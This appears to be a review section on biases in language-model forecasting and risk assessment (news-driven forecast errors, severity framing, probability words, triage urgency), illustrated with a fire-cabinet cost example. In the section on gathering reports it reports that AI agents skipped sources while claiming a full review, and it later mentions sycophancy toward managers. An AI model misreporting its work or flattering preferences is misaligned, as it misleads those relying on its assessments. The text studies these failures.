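News can add errors to a forecast as well as information. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 questions about events in the first seven months of 2025. Each model answered every question once with only the question and its date, and once with up to ten news extracts from before that date. Each topic had 25 questions, so the four models gave 100 answers per topic in each condition.

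| Topic | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| All topics (out of 600) | 382 | 373 |

News extracts helped on some topics and hurt on others, with almost no overall effect. On technology, Claude and DeepSeek each got four fewer answers right with the extracts, GPT-4.1 got two fewer, and GPT-5 got the same number. Because all four models answered the same 25 questions, a few misleading extracts could explain the whole drop.

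Two of the printed examples show how a headline can mislead. One question was whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news the model correctly answered "no", but after reading about record highs it changed to "yes". Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. In the other example, a model correctly rated it unlikely that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but reversed its forecast after reading headlines that a rise was likely, treating a rumour as a decision.

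The mistaken forecast about shares was too hopeful from the point of view of most investors, and the one about tariffs was too gloomy from the point of view of most importers. In both cases the model leaned towards whatever the headlines were discussing, which resembles yes-bias more than valence bias. In a third example, the news pulled the model towards "no". A question about applications to MATS, an academic programme, brought up articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered as if the question were about trucks.

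The study's probability scores can't show whether such errors have an overall direction, because the models seem to have used the confidence field in two ways. In the question about shares, "no" came with a confidence of 0.34, which makes sense as the chance of "yes". In the question about tariffs, "no" came with 0.85, which must mean confidence in "no". The paper's Brier formula treats every number as the chance of "yes". This would explain how GPT-4.1 could get 88% of the geopolitical questions right without news and still have a Brier score of 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. This problem doesn't affect the counts of correct answers.

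### Forecasts of AI progress

AI is hard to forecast, even for people who follow it closely. In a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they were not sceptical about progress.

| | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
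|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

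The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench by 7 points and underestimated it on Cybench by 20. Across the four benchmarks in the table, their forecasts were about 7 points too low on average. The revenue forecast was also too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, the growth rates many forecasters had in mind would have led to at most about $19 billion.

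Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and AI did solve one. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little, and a list of known misses leaves out the forecasts that came true or were too high. According to Alexander, some experts doubt that AI is an exception.

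A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI may underrate both new medicines and new cyberattacks, so this error is not in itself a valence bias. A model's forecasts would be falsely reassuring if it underestimated mainly the dangers.

The AI Digest survey included three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the events were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance of that result, so three questions are far too few to establish a bias towards reassurance.

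The forecast about weapons is still instructive because it came from people who were worried about AI. Three-quarters of them saw a greater than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. But many doubted that models would soon give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 reached that level before the end of the year.

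## Risk assessments written with AI help

Language models rate some risks lower than human experts do and others higher. In one cybersecurity study, five models gave a supplier's security practices about half the risk rating that professionals did. In another, models often gave software flaws higher severity scores than the official scores set by people. Medical chatbots also make errors in both directions. A risk assessment combines many such judgements, so the errors can add up or cancel out.

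### The cost of a wrong estimate

Suppose a housing company wants to install the invented home battery in its buildings. There is a 20% chance of a fire that would cost $10 million, and fireproof cabinets for $1.8 million would remove the risk. The expected loss is the probability times the damage, 0.20 × $10 million = $2 million, so the cabinets are worth buying. If an assessment put the chance at 15%, the expected loss would be $1.5 million and the company would reject the cabinets.

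An overestimate can be just as costly. If the cabinets cost $2.3 million, an estimate of 25% would lead the company to buy them even though they would not be worth the price.

| Estimated chance of a fire | Expected loss | Cabinets for $1.8 million | Cabinets for $2.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.5 million | Reject (mistake) | Reject |
| 20% (correct) | $2.0 million | Buy | Reject |
| 25% | $2.5 million | Buy | Buy (mistake) |

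On average, wrongly rejecting the cheaper cabinets costs the company $200,000, and wrongly buying the more expensive ones costs $300,000. Safety can suffer either way, because a fire may injure people and money wasted on cabinets can't be spent on smoke alarms.

An error in the estimated probability changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across the break-even probability, which is the price of the safeguard divided by the loss. The break-even probability is 18% for the cheaper cabinets and 23% for the more expensive ones, so an error of 4 percentage points in the wrong direction is enough to change the decision. If the cabinets cost $500,000, the break-even probability would be 5%, and even an estimate of 10% would lead to the right decision.

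### Gathering and summarising reports

The assessment starts with a search for reports of earlier fires. An AI agent may leave some of them unread and still claim a full review, as many did in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. Skipping reports makes a product look safer. If the company's estimate is proportional to the number of known fires, overlooking a quarter of them lowers it from 20% to 15%.

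The choice of sources can raise or lower the estimated risk. Weibo's system selected posts that were more positive than the full set, and a similar bias in a search for battery reviews would lower the estimate. A search of news stories could raise it, because the media pay disproportionate attention to accidents, as they did with aviation.

Summaries also introduce errors. Toning down the source material would mostly make risks look smaller, because the reports that matter most to a risk assessment describe harm. Leaving out a caveat could push the estimate either way. Some models discuss their own makers' controversies more favourably than those of other companies, so a firm that asks an AI supplier's model to assess that supplier could get a risk rating that is too low.

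### Rating severity

The wording of a headline can change how severe a model considers an event, even if the facts stay the same. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first coded 63,926 headlines from three Chinese news outlets on a five-level scale, from objective description to a combination of several manipulative devices. The top two levels, which include suspense and threats, made up 15.5% of technology headlines, compared with 25.2% for health and 7.3% for finance. These figures don't separate alarming headlines from enthusiastic ones, so they don't show which way technology headlines would shift a model's assessment.

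In a separate experiment, four Chinese models rated the severity of 30 real and 30 invented events from 1 to 5, based on differently worded headlines. Compared with an objective headline, emotional wording with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and positive wording lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

The alarming headlines also changed how the numbers appeared and may have been stronger, so the larger upward shift doesn't show that the models are more sensitive to bad news. The effect was smaller for headlines that outlets had published. In 29 pairs about the same events, the manipulative headline raised the severity rating by 0.19 to 0.54 points. Zhou and Zhang also tested 20 people and found an effect in the same direction, but that test appears to have measured how misleading a headline seemed rather than how severe the event was, so it is unclear whether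 people's severity ratings would shift as much.

Supplying the body of the article reduced the severity bias by 54% to 80%, depending on the model. If these percentages refer to the upward shift, as the paper suggests, a shift of 0.16 to 0.35 points remained.

To see how such shifts could affect the housing company's decision, suppose each point on its severity scale represents a doubling of the loss, and the chance of a fire stays at 20%.

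| Wording and source | Shift in rating | Implied loss | Expected loss | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective headline | 0 | $10.0 million | $2.0 million | None |
| Positive headline | −0.5 | $7.1 million | $1.4 million | Rejects the $1.8 million cabinets |
| Alarming headline | +0.75 | $16.8 million | $3.4 million | Buys the $2.3 million cabinets |
| Alarming headline with article, smallest remaining shift | +0.16 | $11.2 million | $2.2 million | None |
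| Alarming headline with article, largest remaining shift | +0.35 | $12.7 million | $2.5 million | Buys the $2.3 million cabinets |

Even with the full article, the choice of model could decide whether the company wastes its money.

### Two cybersecurity tests with opposite results

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 50 cybersecurity and IT professionals. The models and the professionals rated the risk in a fictional supplier's answers to 18 security questions, scoring each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). In one answer, the supplier said it had listed about 85% of its software in an inventory that staff updated by hand.

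The models' ratings averaged 1.94, and the professionals' averaged 3.60. The two sets of ratings largely matched on which answers were the most worrying, with a correlation of 0.81. Senior professionals and specialists gave higher ratings (3.87) than their less experienced colleagues (3.12), so their ratings were further from the models'.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but their baseline is the opinion of professionals. Nobody knows how often a supplier with these answers suffers a breach, and one that does nearly everything right may deserve a 2. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. Ratings can't go below 0, so scattered opinions about a small risk tend to average too high. Finally, the scale has no units, so a person's 4 and a model's 2 could represent the same chance of a breach.

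The errors mostly went the other way in Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), *Narratives Mislead*. Eight models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, read 240 reports of software flaws from Huntr, a website where people can earn rewards for finding flaws. The models scored each flaw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard 0-to-10 scale. The baseline was the score that the software's maker and the person who reported the flaw had agreed on.

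Feng and colleagues tried 30 combinations of models and prompts. Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one scored 91% too high. The share scored too low ranged from 7% to 48%, so the combinations that overestimated least may have had no clear bias in either direction. With prompts that included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Some of this overestimation would happen without any bias, because flaws near the bottom of the scale can hardly be scored too low.

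The researchers studied four reports in depth to find the causes. One report described a flaw that let attackers overwrite files, and suggested they could use it to plant malicious software. Every model that gave a usable rating assumed a serious leak of confidential data, although the agreed score recorded no leak. The models also treated missing information as the worst case. Feng and colleagues point out that a high score needs only one plausible attack, while a low score requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which a report rarely provides.

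The two studies used different models and scales, but their results may differ partly because of who wrote the texts. People who report flaws usually earn more for severe ones, so they have a reason to stress the worst that could happen. Suppliers want to pass the check, and Pinto and colleagues made their fictional supplier's answers mostly positive because real ones are. In both studies, the models' ratings leaned in the direction that would have suited the writer. If the writers' slant caused this, an assessment based on a battery maker's brochures would be too reassuring, and one based on complaints from people suing the maker would be too alarming. Researchers could test this by having a supplier and a critic describe the same facts.

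There is strong pressure to automate such ratings. According to *From Description to Score* (2025), by mid-2024 the US National Vulnerability Database had analysed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 flaws recorded since that February. The backlog delayed the severity scores that organisations use to decide what to repair first.

### Estimating probability

An engineer's report may call a fire "unlikely" without giving a number, and models tend to assign such words higher probabilities than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers from 0 to 100 that 19 models gave for eleven probability words with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models gave higher numbers than people for both negative words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", and positive ones, such as "likely". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put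 at about 51% and people at about 37%.

In the paper, people's numbers for the opposites "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 and the models' numbers add up to 95.7, so the models' numbers are about 5 points higher per word on average. For "improbable" and "probable", they are nearly 4 points higher per word. The gap between the models and people was only about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, although the abstract stresses the bias for negative words. That difference was of borderline significance, and it was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

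A shift of 5 percentage points is enough to change the housing company's decision. If the engineer writes "unlikely" and means 20%, a model may read it as 25% and recommend the $2.3 million cabinets. The error reverses when a person reads a model's report. If the model estimates 20% and writes "unlikely", the reader may take it to mean 15%, and the company may reject the $1.8 million cabinets.

Petridis and colleagues note that a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model uses it for will be too reassured about side effects but too pessimistic about a recovery. The error comes from misreading the word, regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad.

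The reversal also depends on a model using a word in the same sense when writing as when reading. To check this, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked the model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the first by 4.5 points on average. For a small Llama 3 model, the average difference was 27.7 points, which is worse than the 25 points expected if it had always answered 50.

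Even when a model uses words for uncertainty consistently, they may not match how often it is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical ratings of 115 expressions and used them to interpret models' expressions of doubt about their own answers. Under this interpretation, GPT-4o's wording on one set of school mathematics problems was worse than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Asking a model for a number avoids confusion about what a word means, but the number can still be wrong.

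Some organisations already use models as substitutes for a panel of experts. SaferAI, which studies AI risks, used one to estimate how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine human experts estimated the figures for a ransomware scenario, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also estimated these figures, playing five different experts. The study used a model because one scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, there were nine scenarios in total, and only nine of the 43 experts invited had agreed to take part.

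The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. However, its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower. This matters because the estimated yearly loss is a product:

attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

If a model underestimates each of the three quantities by 30%, its estimate of the loss will be 66% too low (0.7³ = 0.34), even if it estimates the chance of success correctly.

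The experts' figures are themselves estimates, not records of real damage, and they varied most for these same quantities. Murray and colleagues say the model resembled the more conservative experts, but they accept that its estimates of total risk may be systematically too low. They had one expert check all the model's figures for implausible values, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

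Yes-bias can push an estimate up instead. A yes-bias of 5 points would turn a 20% chance of a fire into 25%.

### Choosing a response

Medical triage directly tests this last step, because the model has to decide how urgently a patient needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for this kind of advice in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 patient descriptions and tested 16 versions of each. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

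The AI system chose too little urgency in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies and too much in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could have stayed at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this a pull towards the middle of the scale. Only one kind of error is possible at each end, so neither figure alone can show whether the system overestimates or underestimates urgency overall. Even if all of the roughly 46 errors in intermediate cases had been towards less urgent care, overestimates would still have been slightly more common (83 against about 79). But the test had twice as many patients who could have stayed at home as emergencies, and a missed emergency does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

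The emergency figure is based on four descriptions of two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test with strokes and other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers.

In borderline cases, recommendations also changed more often when family or friends played down the symptoms (32 of 240 answers, compared with 8 of 240 otherwise). According to the abstract, most of the changes were towards less urgent care, but the majority was only 21 of 40.

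In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the basic versions of the same 60 descriptions. The share of emergencies that the models rated too low depended heavily on the format of the question and answer.

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
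| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in everyday language | One of four letters only | 21% |
| Rewritten in everyday language | Free text | 50% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because the free-text advice was typically to see someone the same day and to go to an emergency department under certain conditions. The scoring system had no category for such advice and counted it as "within 24 to 48 hours". In a company's risk assessment, a form that allows only "high", "medium" or "low" could lose conditions in the same way, for example by reducing "safe if the storage room stays below 30 degrees" to "low risk".

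Across all 60 descriptions, the free-text answers were too urgent slightly more often than not urgent enough (170 against 137 judgements). Overestimates of urgency were more than twice as common as underestimates when test results or other measurements were available, but slightly less common when only symptoms were.

Results from real patients are also mixed. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. All seven tended to rate patients as more urgent than the doctors on duty did, but their errors in predicting hospital admission varied in direction. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen wrongly predicted admission three to five times as often as they missed one, while the faster version of GPT-5 missed more than three-quarters of admissions. The researchers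 did not follow the patients afterwards, so the baseline was again human judgement.

Newer models make fewer errors in at least one field. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5's errors were nearly balanced, with too little urgency in 4.7% of its answers and too much in 5.3%. Grok 4.1 erred towards reassurance, with too little urgency in 13.3% and too much in 7.3%. Both models' rates of too little urgency are within the 2% to 17.2% range reported in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of AI triage tools, and their rates of too much urgency are below its range of 8% to 29%.

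Managers who ask for advice often already have a preference. If the sycophancy that Parikh measured in personal choices carries over to business decisions, the recommendation will lean towards that preference.

### Remedies

Giving the model the full source has the best direct support, because adding the article body removed more than half of the headline effect in all four models that Zhou and Zhang tested. Adding test results and other measurements also raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing needless appointments. It did not help with emergencies, where the share of answers with too little urgency rose from 47% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In some of these answers, ChatGPT Health cited the patient's normal results as reassuring.

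A full source is little help if it is slanted, as the reports from Huntr show. Feng and colleagues reorganised four of them to separate the effects the reporter had demonstrated from those the reporter only claimed. One of the four described a flaw that let someone change an account's email address without the password. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1 from the original report and 4.2 from the reorganised one. It is hard to tell whether 4.2 is more accurate, because the two published scores for this flaw are 3.5 and 8.1.

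Supplying a base rate worked for the simple control questions in *OptimismBench*. But a new battery may have no close precedent, and the choice of comparison can then also introduce bias.

It takes little extra work to ask a model for both the chance of a fire and the chance of no fire. Subtracting the second answer from 100% gives another estimate of the chance of a fire, and averaging the two estimates can remove a bias towards answering yes. A model that favours good outcomes would still underestimate the chance of a fire.

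Asking separately for the strongest adverse case could bring back facts that a summary left out, such as the fire service's warning. The evidence for this is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. The models in *Narratives Mislead* already treated speculation about attacks as fact, and asking for more speculation could make that worse. Feng and colleagues' reorganised reports suggest a safer arrangement, because they quote the feared consequences in a separate field that does not count towards the score. The researchers did not test a request for the adverse case by itself.

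Using several models reduces random errors but not a bias that the models share. All five models in the supplier study had lower averages than the professionals, so combining them left a gap of 1.66 points. Even random errors shrink less than one might hope if the models tend to make the same ones. For *n* models whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average, as a share of one model's error, is

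√(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.59 between the scores of ten models. If their errors were equally correlated, averaging five models would reduce the typical error by only 18%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. Averaging models from different developers is better than averaging several from one, since OpenAI's models were the most alike in that study.

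Warning a model about optimism can backfire. The warning in *OptimismBench* seems to have simply lowered GPT-5.4's estimates, by 3.5 points on average. The same reduction would turn a 20% chance of a fire into 16.5%. A warning meant to make the model more careful would then lead the company to reject the $1.8 million cabinets. The strict prompt in *SoundnessBench* made models less lenient, but it overcorrected.

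Calculation errors are easier to fix. Two models in Feng and colleagues' study described a flaw whose correct score was 10.0 and then answered 9.8. An ordinary program can apply the scoring formula without such mistakes. Similarly, a model can estimate the chance of a fire and the likely damage, and a spreadsheet can multiply them.

Human review is the most common recommendation, but the studies that recommend it offer little evidence of how well it works. Pinto and colleagues say they validated it, but the professionals in their study rated the supplier without seeing the models' ratings, so the study does not show whether reviewers would have corrected those ratings. Reviewers can also be inconsistent. *From Description to Score* cites a study in which 68% of participants changed their severity ratings when they assessed the same software flaws again.

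A company with too many assessments to check might send people only the ones about which the model is unsure. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), this method would have missed all 23 emergencies that the chatbots underrated, because they reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so their confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to check. The company could instead check a random sample, plus every case near the break-even probability, which would not depend on the model's reported confidence.

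A reviewer who sees the model's 15% first may also choose an estimate close to it. The reviewer can avoid this by writing down an independent estimate before seeing the model's, and the company then has two sets of forecasts. Once it knows which fires happened, it can calculate the signed error of each set and learn whether the model, the reviewer or both have underestimated the risk.
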